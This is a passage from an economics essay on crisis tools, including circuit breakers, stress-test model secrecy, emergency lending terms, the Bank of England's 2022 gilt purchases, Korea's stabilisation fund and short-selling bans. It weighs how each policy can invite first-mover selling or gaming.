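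The Federal Reserve (the Fed) stopped the run by making it safer to wait. From 23 March, a Fed facility lent to banks that bought assets from the funds, which let the funds raise cash without draining their weekly liquid assets. Daily flows at institutional prime funds then improved by about 1.5 percentage points, and the funds with the lowest liquid assets recovered most. Offshore funds held the same kinds of assets but could not use the facility, and they recovered more slowly and by less. The Fed had announced the facility on 18 March, but the announcement was not enough to stop the run. The facility did not yet cover certificates of deposit, one of the funds' main holdings, and investors withdrew another 11% before it opened.

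In July 2023 the SEC abolished the gates and ended the link between fees and weekly liquid assets. It also raised the minimum for those assets from 30% to 50%, so that funds would enter a crisis with more cash. Institutional prime funds must now charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5% of their assets in a day, unless the cost of meeting them is negligible. The fee protects investors who stay by making those who leave pay for the asset sales they cause. Investors can still try to leave the day before, but they can't watch the day's withdrawals build up the way they could watch the published ratio fall towards 30%.

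### China's four-day circuit breaker

A circuit breaker halts trading after a large price move to give people time to think and find buyers. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes it as the standard but poorly understood tool against runs in securities markets. It also prevents shareholders from selling during the halt, much as a gate prevents investors from withdrawing money from a fund.

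China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index fell through both levels on the first day, with the second halt coming a few minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% almost at once, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Hui Chen, an economist who studies such halts, told MIT Sloan that it was "clearly not a successful experiment".

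*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) had already shown in theory that traders who fear a halt may bring their trades forward and so make price movements larger. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this for a whole market over time. In the model, volatility rises sharply as the price nears the trigger, which makes the market more likely to reach it. The paper calls this the "magnet effect". Trading also surges, and large falls become more likely relative to large rises. In the 2017 draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang, a breaker on falling prices also tends to lower the price.

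People who have borrowed to buy shares have the strongest reason to sell before a market closure. Prices can change while nobody can sell, so these investors need to reduce their debts before the closure starts. They are usually the optimists, and once they are selling, more pessimistic investors set the price.

The magnet effect is difficult to measure because a market that has already fallen by 4% is likely to be volatile anyway, so high volatility near a trigger doesn't show that the trigger caused it. Chen and colleagues report that their data support the model's predictions, but that week the yuan was also falling and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. On 11 January the market fell by about 5% again with no breaker in place. The breaker can't explain why investors wanted to sell, though it helps to explain the rush after each reopening.

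The US circuit breaker has a better record. It halts trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall in the S&P 500 and again after 13%, and closes the market for the day only after 20%. It tripped at 7% on four days in March 2020, and the market did not reach 13% on any of them. On 16 March the index finished the day down 12%, about one percentage point short of the next trigger, which is evidence against a strong pull toward it. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, although the exchanges were judging their own rule.

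The evidence on pausing trading in single shares is mixed. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found that pauses on the Nasdaq exchange interrupted price trends and helped the market find a new price, but that volatility and trading costs were higher afterwards.

A wider gap between triggers and a shorter halt both reduce the reward for selling first. In the United States, someone who still held shares after the first halt would be unable to sell for another 15 minutes if the market fell six more percentage points. In China, a shareholder would be unable to sell until the next day if the market fell just two more points, and it often moved more than that in a day.

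Officials could also base the halt on volatility instead of a price level, which weakens the magnet effect in the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*. Traders would have a less obvious threshold to trade ahead of, though they might still learn to estimate it. Another problem, raised by Subrahmanyam, is that traders who expect the main market to close may switch to a smaller one and increase volatility there, even if the halt will cover both.

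### When the price already includes the rescue

Regulators could use a bank's share price, rather than a fixed number, to decide when to act. Traders know a great deal about banks, so a low share price might be a sign that a bank needs help. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) explains why this can defeat itself. If traders expect a rescue, they include its value in the price, so the price may no longer be low enough to show that the bank needs help.

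Suppose a regulator wants to rescue every firm worth less than 60, and a rescue adds 30 to a firm's value. If traders know the true values and expect the regulator to succeed, prices will be as follows.

| Value without a rescue | Rescue? | Market price |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Yes | 55 |
| 35 | Yes | 65 |
| 55 | Yes | 85 |
| 65 | No | 65 |
| 85 | No | 85 |
| 95 | No | 95 |

A firm priced at 85 could be worth 55 and about to be rescued, or it could be sound and worth 85. Every price between 60 and 90 is ambiguous in this way.

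If a regulator relies only on the price and does not help firms priced at 85, traders will mark the weak one down to 55. But a price of 55 shows that the firm needs help, so traders will expect a rescue and bid the price back up to 85. In such cases, no price is consistent with what the regulator will do after seeing it. Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford noticed a similar problem in 1997 for central banks that base policy on inflation forecasts.

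The regulator can solve this problem if it has good information of its own. The two firms priced at 85 differ by 30 in underlying value, so if the regulator's own estimate is never wrong by 15 or more, it can always tell which is which. Bond and colleagues found that a regulator with fairly precise information can carry out the policy it wants. With moderately precise information, it may misread the market and intervene too much or too little, and with poor information it can't learn what it needs from the price. Market prices are therefore a poor replacement for bank inspectors, whom the regulator needs to interpret the prices.

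The paper also suggests that the regulator could follow several of a firm's securities, publish its own information, or create a security that pays out only if the regulator intervenes. In the example, that security would be worth its full payout for the firm worth 55 and nothing for the firm worth 85, so it would separate the two. But a later paper by Bond and Goldstein, *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, found that a government does better to limit transparency in some respects.

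The problem arises only when the intervention helps the people who own the security. If a regulator closes a failing bank and sells its assets cheaply to repay depositors, shareholders lose, and a low price becomes an even clearer sign of trouble. But this kind of trigger does badly on the first-mover test, because shareholders who expect to lose from an intervention have a strong incentive to sell before other people expect it.

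### Should banks see the stress test models?

Banks can also anticipate regulators. In its annual stress test, the Fed uses models to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession. Since 2020, the result has set the bank's stress capital buffer, the capital it must hold on top of the basic minimum. The buffer is the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year's planned dividends, and is at least 2.5%.

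A projected fall of 3 percentage points and dividends of 0.5 points give a buffer of 3.5%. If a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets can reduce the projected fall by half a point, it needs $5 billion less capital. The bank would therefore gain a lot from knowing exactly how the models work.

*Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr 2025), by Michael Barr, a Fed governor formerly in charge of bank supervision, gives an example of what banks can do even without the full models. In the late 2010s, some banks bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But in a real downturn, the hedges would have become too expensive to renew. Supervisors eventually dealt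 with the practice.

Publishing the model thus rewards banks for rearranging their assets before the test, whether or not this makes them safer. Barr thinks they would also crowd into the assets that the model treats most leniently. His *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) warns of a "model monoculture", in which banks neglect their own risk models and copy the Fed's. One mistake in the Fed's model could then become a weakness in every large bank.

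Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), agree that keeping a stress test's model secret deters gaming, but they point out that it may also lead banks to avoid useful lending for fear of failing the test. In their analysis, a regulator that can choose the pass mark should publish the model if it is sufficiently unsure about the banks' characteristics, and can set a stricter standard instead of relying on secrecy.

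Supporters of disclosure mostly argue from fairness and accuracy. Waller (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, expected disclosure to increase accountability and bring feedback that would improve the models. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained of "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and the lack of a meaningful appeals process, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). These are reasonable complaints about a number that determines how much capital a bank must hold, but they don't answer the objection about gaming.

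Both sides can cite the first American stress test, in 2009. The authorities published the scenario, the basic method and each bank's result, but not the detailed models. They told 10 of the 19 institutions to raise $75 billion between them. This news could have started a run, but the government had promised to supply any capital that private investors would not, so people with money in a weak bank knew that it would get the capital. Nine of the ten raised it privately.

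Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024 for a say in the models and scenarios. The Fed had just announced that it would seek public comment on them, and it went further in 2025:

- In April 2025 it proposed to average each bank's results over two years.
- In October 2025 it published the models for comment and proposed to seek views on the scenarios every year. Barr was the only governor to vote against.
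- In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept existing buffers in place until 2027, so that it could calculate new ones with models that took the comments into account. Barr (2026) objected that the buffers were out of date.
- On 30 September 2026 it adopted the reforms by six votes to one, as reported by Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.

Under the final rules, the Fed will ask for comments each year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. Averaging begins in 2028. The Fed expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much change in their overall level, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Barr doubts that the overall level will change so little. He calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about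 $115 billion. In its proposal, the Fed said a new model of bank revenue would largely offset this, but that model relies partly on the industry's own estimates, which banks have a reason to make optimistic.

Some details of the reform make gaming harder. Banks with large trading operations will face two versions of a sudden market shock, and the larger loss will count, so a hedge against only one version may be wasted. Averaging halves the amount by which a hedge held for a single test reduces a bank's buffer. But it also means that a real increase in risk will take two years to show up in full.

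The comment process may favour the banks. They have good reason to object when a model overstates their losses and no reason to speak up when it understates them, so the models could become more lenient over time. The models could also become stale. Barr cites the official stress tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies, which had become formulaic before 2008 and missed the risks that were building up. Nobody can measure the effect of the new rules until banks have been through a few tests under them. After passing the 2026 test, the largest banks paid out record sums to shareholders, which fits Barr's prediction that they would hold less spare capital, but high profits could explain the payouts just as well.

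Barr would prefer to stop using the test as a trigger. The Fed would set capital buffers by ordinary regulation, high enough to replace what the test now requires, and keep the test as a way to look for weaknesses. Banks would gain much less by gaming it, and the Fed would no longer have a legal reason to publish the models. However, a fixed buffer takes less account of how risky each bank is, so a bank could take more risk without holding more capital. Barr would therefore let the Fed impose higher requirements on individual banks in exceptional cases, which would bring back some of the discretion that the banks sued to restrict.

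## Setting the size, price and end date of a rescue

Officials can also fight a crisis by lending to the institutions in trouble or buying what they need to sell. A backstop is a public promise to do this if private lenders and buyers don't. Its designers have to decide who qualifies, what the help costs, how much is available and when it ends. Banks, borrowers and traders study these terms, and some change their behavior to profit from them.

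The traditional advice comes from Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, who wrote in 1873 that in a panic, a central bank should lend freely, against good collateral, at a high rate. The collateral protects the central bank from losses. The high rate discourages borrowers who don't need the money and gives the rest a reason to repay soon.

### Lending below the reserve rate

In March 2023 the Fed lent freely against good collateral, but cheaply. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had large losses on long-term bonds because interest rates had risen. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed it. Arseneau, Klee and colleagues (2025), in *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 2023 Banking Turmoil*, estimate that up to $1.85 trillion of uninsured deposits at other banks was at risk. That weekend the government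 guaranteed all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had also failed, and the Fed announced the Bank Term Funding Program.

Under the program, banks could borrow for up to a year against Treasuries and government-backed mortgage bonds. The Fed valued these bonds at their face value, so a bank with a $100 bond that would sell for only $85 could still borrow $100. Banks could repay early without penalty. The interest rate, fixed for the life of each loan, was 0.1 percentage points above a market rate that reflects what traders expect the Fed's own rate to be over the coming year.

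This formula went wrong in late 2023, when traders began to expect rate cuts. The cost of a new loan fell below the interest that the Fed was paying banks on their reserves, the money they keep on deposit with it. On 24 January 2024, Bloomberg reported, banks could borrow at 4.88%, which was 0.52 points less than they earned on reserves. A bank that borrowed $1 billion and left it at the Fed would therefore make

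$1 billion × (5.40% − 4.88%) = $5.2 million a year

The main risk was that the Fed would cut the rate on reserves before the year was over. If it did, the bank could repay the loan, so the trade was close to a perfect one-way bet. The Fed kept the reserve rate at 5.4% until mid-September 2024 and then cut it to 4.9%. A bank that borrowed on 24 January and repaid in September would have made about $3.4 million.

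Outstanding loans had been steady at about $120 billion for several months, then rose by more than $50 billion from mid-November to a peak of $168 billion. *Inside the BTFP Subsidy* (Klein, 2025) found that credit unions, which pay no tax, were among the most aggressive borrowers. If the extra $50 billion had all earned 0.52% for a year, borrowers would have made $260 million at the Fed's expense. That is little compared with the deposits at risk in March 2023, but by then the subsidy was doing nothing to calm depositors.

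The Federal Reserve (2024) ended the trade at 7 p.m. on 24 January by announcing that the interest rate on new loans would be at least as high as the reserve rate on the day of the loan. The change took effect immediately, so banks had no time to borrow on the old terms. A week later, outstanding loans had fallen to $165 billion.

The Fed could have set this minimum at the start. The loan rate was also below the reserve rate in the spring of 2023, but Arseneau and colleagues found that borrowing then depended little on the rate. Borrowing became very sensitive to the rate only after the panic had passed. A minimum would therefore probably have deterred few of the banks that needed help, while stopping most of those that borrowed later for profit.

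### Missing payments to qualify

The Fed was more careful about eligibility. It accepted only bonds that a bank had owned on 12 March 2023, the day it announced the program. Otherwise a bank could have bought a bond for $85 the following week and borrowed $100 against it.

Such a cut-off date works because nobody can change what they owned in the past. When US states settled their deceptive-lending lawsuits against the mortgage company Countrywide, they instead accepted a condition that borrowers could still choose to meet. On 6 October 2008, Countrywide agreed to offer easier terms on subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records) if the borrower was at least 60 days behind on payments. Some borrowers could get interest rates as low as 3.5%. Countrywide said it would start contacting people on 1 December, which gave those who were up to date almost exactly enough time to miss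 two payments.

Mayer, Morrison and colleagues (2014), in *Mortgage Modification and Strategic Behavior*, tested whether people did this. They could not simply count missed payments at Countrywide, because unemployment was rising and house prices were falling across the country. They therefore compared its borrowers with people who had similar loans that other companies handled, and calculated

effect = (change at Countrywide) − (change at other companies)

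Countrywide's monthly delinquency rate rose by 0.54 percentage points more than the comparison group's, a relative increase of 10%. On these figures, the settlement caused about one in eleven of the new delinquencies at Countrywide. The increase was largest among borrowers who otherwise seemed least likely to default.

An earlier version of the study (Mayer, Morrison and colleagues, 2011), which put the overall increase at 13%, included two further checks. Countrywide's borrowers did not fall behind more than before on their credit cards or second mortgages, which the settlement did not cover. Defaults also did not rise among Countrywide customers whose type of mortgage was ineligible. This pattern is hard to explain unless some people stopped paying on purpose.

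Li and Zhao studied the same settlement and estimated that by January 2009 it had added about nine percentage points to a default rate of 30%. Their figure includes people who were already behind when the settlement was announced, so it isn't directly comparable with the monthly one. They also found the most strategic default among riskier loans. This disagreement matters for policy because a quick check of borrowers' finances would catch people gaming the rule who had plenty of unused credit, but would miss those who were already close to default.

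Checking everyone's finances also takes time, and some people lose their homes while they wait. The federal government's own program had stricter checks, and most observers thought it failed to meet its original goals. A cut-off date would have removed the incentive to stop paying, but also excluded people who lost their jobs the following month. Given the size of the effect that Mayer and colleagues found, a quick rule that some people abuse may still be better than a slow one, although they left open whether the benefits exceeded the cost.

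### Thirteen days of gilt purchases

An end date stops people from relying on a rescue indefinitely, but it also means everyone knows when the buying will stop. The Bank of England faced this problem in autumn 2022, when it bought British government bonds, known as gilts, to stop a wave of forced selling.

The sellers were liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which pension schemes used to hold more gilts than they could buy with their own money. Suppose a fund has 100 from its investors, borrows 200 and buys 300 of gilts. If gilt prices fall by 20%, the gilts are worth 240 and the investors' share shrinks to 40. The fund now holds six times its investors' money, up from three. To get back to three, it has to sell 120 of gilts, half of what it holds. Those sales push prices down further, which forces other funds to sell.

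This spiral began after the government announced large tax cuts on 23 September. The yield on 30-year gilts rose by 1.3 percentage points in three trading days. Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) describe this in *Financial stability buy/sell tools* as three times larger than any other move over a similar period. Pension schemes could typically have put more money into the funds, but not quickly enough. Hauser (2022), a Bank official, said in the speech *Thirteen days in October* that the Bank would have preferred to lend, but the funds already had too much debt.

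On 28 September the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts a day until 14 October, or up to £65 billion over 13 working days. Stapleton reports in *Bank of England announces additional measures to support LDI and gilt market* that the Bank offered to buy up to £40 billion in the first eight auctions but bought only about £5 billion. It then doubled the daily limit for the last five days, raising the total on offer to £90 billion. It bought £19.3 billion in total, three-quarters of it in the final week.

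The Bank bought so little partly because it was strict about price. It ranked offers by their discount to the market price and rejected any that fell short of a minimum discount. It kept the minimum secret before each auction so that only people who needed to sell would offer the Bank a good price. The discounts it obtained were small, with average yields at most about 0.05 percentage points above market yields, but the market price was itself depressed.

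When the pensions industry pleaded for more time, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, replied on 11 October that the funds had "three days left". The pound fell below $1.10 and US shares dropped, according to Bloomberg's *BOE’s Bailey Has a Message for Funds* (2022). The next day the 30-year yield passed 5%, compared with 3.5% a month earlier, and Central Banking's *BoE sticks to bond-buying deadline amid strains on UK non-banks* linked the new selling to the Bank's statements about the deadline.

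The deadline therefore added to the stress, at least for a day or two. But it also made the funds act, and the Bank's purchases increased after Bailey spoke. If the funds had expected an extension, they could have kept their gilts and hoped for a recovery, relying on the Bank to buy if prices fell. Hauser reports that the Bank had worried about this from the start. When it announced the purchases, yields fell so sharply that the funds had less reason to reduce their debts, which could have left a dangerous amount of selling for the day after the Bank stopped buying.

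The Bank had based the end date on how long the funds would need if they worked fast. A much shorter deadline might have caused the crash it was trying to prevent. The Bank was also lucky, because on 14 October the prime minister dismissed the chancellor, and three days later the new chancellor reversed most of the tax cuts. Gilt yields fell, so nobody knows how the funds would have coped without the Bank's help if the original budget had survived.

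The Bank resold all the gilts between 29 November and 12 January. It set no timetable, so traders could not sell ahead of a known date. Dealers said which gilts they wanted, and the Bank decided which bids to accept. Modelling in Bank Underground's *Stable gilts and stable prices* (2024) suggests that holding the gilts for a very long time would have required interest rates 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher to prevent extra inflation. Loans avoid most of the problem of a slow exit because they have a repayment date. By March 2025, banks had repaid everything they borrowed from the Fed's program.

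### Promises meant to be too large to need using

The Bank of England offered to buy more than it expected to, hoping that a large promise would calm people and leave it with less to buy. Henry Paulson, the US treasury secretary, had made the same argument in July 2008, when he told senators that if people know you have a bazooka, you may not have to use it. He was asking Congress for the power to lend money to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, or buy their shares, without a fixed limit. The two companies owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of home loans.

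Congress granted the power at the end of July. On 7 September the government announced that it was taking control of both companies. The Treasury promised each up to $100 billion and took the right to buy 79.9% of their shares for almost nothing. The shares lost more than 80% of their value the next day. By 2012 the companies had drawn about $187 billion.

The promise failed to prevent this partly because the companies' losses were real and still growing. Also, Paulson wanted private investors to put in new capital, but a rescue would protect the companies' lenders and could ruin their shareholders. The more seriously investors took the threat of a government takeover, the less they wanted to buy shares. The ECB's 2012 promise, by contrast, protected bondholders, who were the ones selling. Paulson's request still helped, because without it the government might have lacked the legal power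 to prevent a default in September.

South Korea's stabilisation fund is at the other extreme. It collects money from banks and other financial firms to buy shares. On 22 November 2026, with the KOSPI share index down by almost half since June, the authorities said they were preparing to activate the fund. *Can 2008-era tool stop the latest market rout?* (Choi, 2026) reported that the index fell another 3.3% the next day. The amounts below come from two Korea Times articles, *Korea's $8.1 bil. market stabilization fund may fall short of stemming rout* (Lee, 2026) and *Taiwan, China tap market rescue funds. Why won't Korea?* (Lee, 2026).

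| | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| Available to the fund at first | About 1 |
| Total that firms have pledged | 10.76 |
| Minimum that one analyst thought necessary | 25–30 |
| Share trading on a busy day | More than 40 |
| Net foreign selling of KOSPI shares in 2026, to 27 November | 224 |

The last figure overstates the mismatch, because other investors bought those shares over eleven months and the fund would not have to buy them all. But the fund is still small, with pledges worth 0.92% of the Korean stock market in March 2020 and 0.25% in November 2026.

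The prospect of the fund still moved prices. The index rose 4.34% on 27 November, which *KOSPI surges over 4%, Kosdaq gains top 8%* (Lee, 2026) attributed to hopes of official support. On 30 November the contributors agreed to enlarge the fund and start paying in, and the index rose another 6.21%. *Seoul stocks surge more than 6% on foreign buying, stabilization fund hopes* (Jun, 2026) reported that foreigners bought a net 2.87 trillion won of shares that day. Small investors, many of whom had been demanding a rescue, sold 2.7 trillion won. Korean institutions sold about 1 trillion won, as much as the fund's first instalment. The fund may not explain all of the buying, since Samsung had just paid 30 trillion won in dividends and some of that money was likely to return to the market.

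On 1 December the fund was still unused, and firms were discussing whether to raise it above 20 trillion won. Korea has set up such funds five times but used them only in 1990, 2003 and 2008, and it spent only about 515 billion won in 2008. In 2020 preparations alone seemed to be enough, although share prices were then recovering around the world.

The authorities have not said what would make them buy, because they fear the effect on the market. One analyst guessed that they would act if the index fell below 5,000, but it closed well below that in November and they bought nothing. Secrecy about timing makes sense for a fund with limited money. But everyone knows how limited the money is, so if the announcement doesn't deter sellers, the purchases probably won't either. The fund also can't do much about the cause of the fall, a worldwide loss of confidence in AI and chip companies. It might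 still help by buying when investors who borrowed to buy shares are being forced to sell.

### Safety in failing together

Rescues can also encourage people to take more risk years before a crisis, because they expect someone else to bear the loss. This is called moral hazard. Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole showed in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012) that it can spread from one bank to another. Some forms of help, such as a cut in interest rates, reach every borrower, and their drawbacks outweigh the benefit of saving a single bank. The authorities will use them only if many banks are in trouble, so each bank that takes a risk makes a rescue more likely for the others.

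Suppose there are ten banks. A cautious bank earns 4 a year. A bank that relies on short-term borrowing earns 6 in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth year a crisis costs it 30 unless the government steps in, in which case it breaks even. The average yearly profit from taking the risk is

without a rescue: 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 30 = 2.4

with a rescue: 0.9 × 6 = 5.4

If the government steps in only when at least five banks are in trouble, a bank should take the risk if it expects at least four others to do so, and otherwise stay cautious. The ten banks may therefore all be cautious or all be reckless, much as the two traders in Obstfeld's game may both hold or both sell. A bank also has a reason to copy the others' risks exactly, because if it takes a different risk that goes bad, it will fail alone and get no rescue.

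The banks would not believe a government promise never to rescue anyone, because once all ten are failing, a rescue is better than letting them collapse. Farhi and Tirole therefore favour limiting the risk in advance, for example by making banks hold more assets they can easily turn into cash.

The Fed's program provides some evidence of moral hazard. *Emergency Lending and Moral Hazard* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2025) found that banks with more access to the program did less to prepare for the next crisis. They were less likely to find other sources of funding or to test whether they could borrow from the Fed's regular lending facility, even though regulators were urging them to do both. Banks that expected trouble might have sought more access, so the study used differences in collateral that existed before the crisis. Some banks had already left the right kind of bonds with the Fed and could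 transfer them with a phone call, while others had left collateral that didn't qualify.

The effect was still there at the end of 2024, when banks had repaid nearly all the loans. Kandrac and Schlusche present this as support for Farhi and Tirole's theory, but it supports only part of it. The evidence shows that banks became complacent after a rescue, but not that they had earlier taken the same risks as one another because they expected to be rescued together.

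Refusing to help also does harm, which is harder to measure because it depends on a panic that didn't happen. The $1.85 trillion of deposits at risk in 2023 is an upper limit, and nobody knows how much of it depositors would have withdrawn. The emergency loans caused no losses, but protecting the depositors of SVB and Signature cost the deposit insurance fund $16.3 billion, which other banks have to replace. Kandrac and Schlusche accept that stopping a spiral of this kind can easily be worth some moral hazard.

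Bagehot's high rate is meant to provide the benefits of a rescue without encouraging people to depend on it. However, a bank that is losing money on old bonds may not be able to afford a high rate for long, and a general cut in interest rates cannot penalize the banks that made it necessary. But the Fed's experience suggests that a central bank can charge more than the Fed did without scaring off banks in a panic, and can raise the price as the panic fades. A rescue can also leave the owners with losses. In 2023 the government protected SVB's depositors but not its shareholders, and removed its senior managers. This gives the owners of other banks a reason to be careful, though large depositors now have less reason to check whether their bank is safe.

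## Making the bet costlier: short-selling bans and Hong Kong in 1998

Officials can also leave the price alone and make the bet more expensive. In the threshold model, this leaves fewer institutions vulnerable to attack. Officials can ban the trade, which is the bluntest method, or change the rule that makes it profitable. Governments have often banned short sales since 2008, and researchers have studied the results closely. Hong Kong's reforms of September 1998 are the best example of changing the rules, although by then the government had also spent heavily on shares.

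### Three weeks without short sales

On the evening of 18 September 2008, three days after Lehman Brothers failed, the SEC banned short sales of 797 financial stocks. Britain had announced a ban on 32 stocks the same day. The American ban ran from 19 September to 8 October. The list grew to nearly 1,000 stocks as the exchanges added companies that the SEC had overlooked, along with manufacturers with large finance businesses, such as General Motors. Eight companies asked to leave the list. A few were brokers and asset managers that made money from other people's short sales and didn't want to look hypocritical.

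The SEC exempted market makers, the dealers who offer to buy and sell at all times and sometimes have to sell shares they don't yet own. The New York Stock Exchange had not exempted them when it banned short sales in September 1931. Buyers then pushed prices up, knowing that almost nobody could sell against them.

Economists disagree about whether a ban should raise prices. Edward Miller argued in 1977 that it should. Suppose half of investors think a share is worth 90 and half think it is worth 110. If everyone can trade, the price settles somewhere in between. If pessimists who don't own the share cannot sell it short, the price moves towards 110. Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia replied in 1987 that sensible buyers will notice that the pessimists are missing and refuse to pay 110. In later models a ban can lower prices, because investors may want a discount on a share whose price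 might not reflect bad news, and that news may come out all at once when the market starts to fall.

### Did the ban raise prices?

*Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2009) compared 465 stocks covered by the ban with 465 that investors could still sell short. The two stocks in each pair traded on the same exchange, had similar market values and trading volumes, and either both had traded options or both lacked them. The pairs were similar before the ban. For example, trading costs averaged 0.74% for stocks on the original list and 0.70% for their partners.

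Short selling in large companies fell by about 77%. It did not stop because market makers could continue. Spreads, the gaps between buying and selling prices, widened sharply for all but the smallest quarter of the companies covered by the ban, and their share prices became more volatile. Anyone who needed to sell bank shares in those weeks paid more to do so.

The effect on prices is harder to measure. The stocks covered by the ban rose steeply when it began, but on the same day the government announced its bank rescue plan, which became the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program. The plan promised help to the same companies. Comparing their stocks with others doesn't isolate the ban's effect, because the rescue helped banks more than the rest of the market.

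Boehmer and colleagues therefore looked at the stocks that the exchanges added from Monday 22 September, when investors already knew about the rescue. If a ban raises prices by shutting out pessimists, these stocks should have risen when they joined the list. They did not rise, and they performed worse than their partners throughout the ban.

This is good but not conclusive evidence against a large effect. Only 61 of the later additions were in the sample, and some were industrial companies with their own problems. Traders may also have guessed over the weekend which companies the SEC had forgotten. Still, nobody has found convincing evidence that the American ban gave prices lasting support.

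### Thirty countries at once

Bans in other countries help isolate the effect of a ban because they didn't all coincide with a bank rescue. *Short-Selling Bans around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2009) used daily data on more than 16,000 stocks in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009. Some governments banned short sales of financial shares only, some banned short sales of all shares, and some did nothing. The bans also started and ended on different dates. These differences made it possible to compare the same stock with and without a ban while accounting for what was happening to stocks elsewhere.

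Short-selling bans made shares harder to trade and prices slower to reflect news, especially bad news. They did not support prices, except possibly in the United States, where the rescue plan may explain the difference. When a company's shares traded in two countries, a ban in its home country widened spreads in both markets, while a ban in the other country widened them only there.

Beber and Pagano found that bans damaged trading most in small companies and in companies without options, whereas Boehmer and colleagues found little effect on the smaller half of the American list. The American result may reflect how little short selling there was in small US financial companies before the ban. Officials elsewhere should probably not assume that a ban would leave trading in small companies unharmed.

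Regulators arguably wanted bad news to affect prices more slowly, since they thought the news was wrong. If they are right, the delay gives people time to calm down, but if they are wrong, people who buy during the ban pay too much. A regulator can't easily tell which is happening during a panic.

Milder rules had better results. In the same 30 countries, requiring investors to disclose their short positions was associated with easier trading. Beber and Pagano cite a similar American example from earlier research by Charles Jones and Owen Lamont. Stocks became harder to trade after a 1932 rule required brokers to get written permission before lending a customer's shares, but easier after a 1938 rule allowed short selling only when the price had ticked up.

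Some evidence does favour the American ban. Lawrence Harris, Ethan Namvar and Blake Phillips tried to remove the effect of the rescue statistically and still found that the stocks covered by the ban did unusually well. But those gains remained after the ban ended. If the lack of short sellers had been holding prices up, prices should have dropped when short selling resumed, so the method may not have removed all of the rescue's effect.

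SEC chairman Christopher Cox said in September that the ban would "restore equilibrium to markets". By the end of December he told Reuters that "on balance the commission would not do it again".

### Betting against the whole index instead

An investor who can't short bank shares can often short something that includes them, such as an index fund. Egle Karmaziene and Valeri Sokolovski found that during the 2008 ban, short sales of the largest exchange-traded fund tracking the S&P 500 rose. The SEC had not banned short sales of such funds, and their shares are easy to borrow and trade.

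Suppose financial companies make up 15% of the index. An investor who wants to bet $15 million against them can short $100 million of the index fund and buy $85 million of the other companies' shares. The purchases offset the short position in those other companies, leaving only the bet against the financial companies. An investor who doesn't buy those shares is betting against every company in the index, so the ban may shift some of the selling pressure to companies that had nothing to do with the crisis.

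Traders could also use options to get around the ban, but this was expensive. Robert Battalio and Paul Schultz found that the cost of trading options on banned stocks rose dramatically, because options dealers normally hedge by selling the shares short and didn't know whether the SEC would keep allowing this. The SEC had also told market makers not to sell short if they knew that doing so would help a customer bet against a banned company. Boehmer and colleagues suspect that this mainly gave dealers a good reason to avoid learning what their customers were doing.

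The ban was therefore an extra cost for a large fund, but closer to a real prohibition for small investors who could not run an $85 million hedge. A regulator can close more of the gaps by extending the ban to index funds, options and futures, but many people use these to protect shares they own, and may sell the shares if they can't buy that protection.

### When a falling share price does the damage

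The best argument for a short-selling ban applies only to companies that depend on their share price to survive. A manufacturer can usually keep operating while its shares fall, but a bank borrows from people who watch its shares and may ask for their money back.

A hypothetical bank has assets of 100 and debts of 90, so its shares should be worth 10. Its lenders want the shares to be worth at least 7% of the combined value of its debts and shares. Short sellers push the shares' value down to 6, which is 6.25% of the new total of 96, and the lenders demand 50 back at once. The bank can get only 80 cents on the dollar in a quick sale, so it must sell 62.5 of its assets to raise the 50. The loss of 12.5 exceeds the shareholders' 10, so the short sellers' bet has proved correct against a bank that was solvent before they made it.

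Markus Brunnermeier, who co-developed the model of predatory trading, and Martin Oehmke formalized this argument in 2014. In their model, short sellers pose no threat to a strong bank but bring down one that is close enough to its lenders' limit. For banks in between, the outcome depends on whether short sellers expect one another to attack, as it does for the currency in Obstfeld's game with reserves of 10. Brunnermeier and Oehmke conclude that a temporary ban might be justified for vulnerable institutions. Other theorists point out that shareholders have a strong reason to buy when short sellers push the price too low, though they need money to do so in the middle of a crisis.

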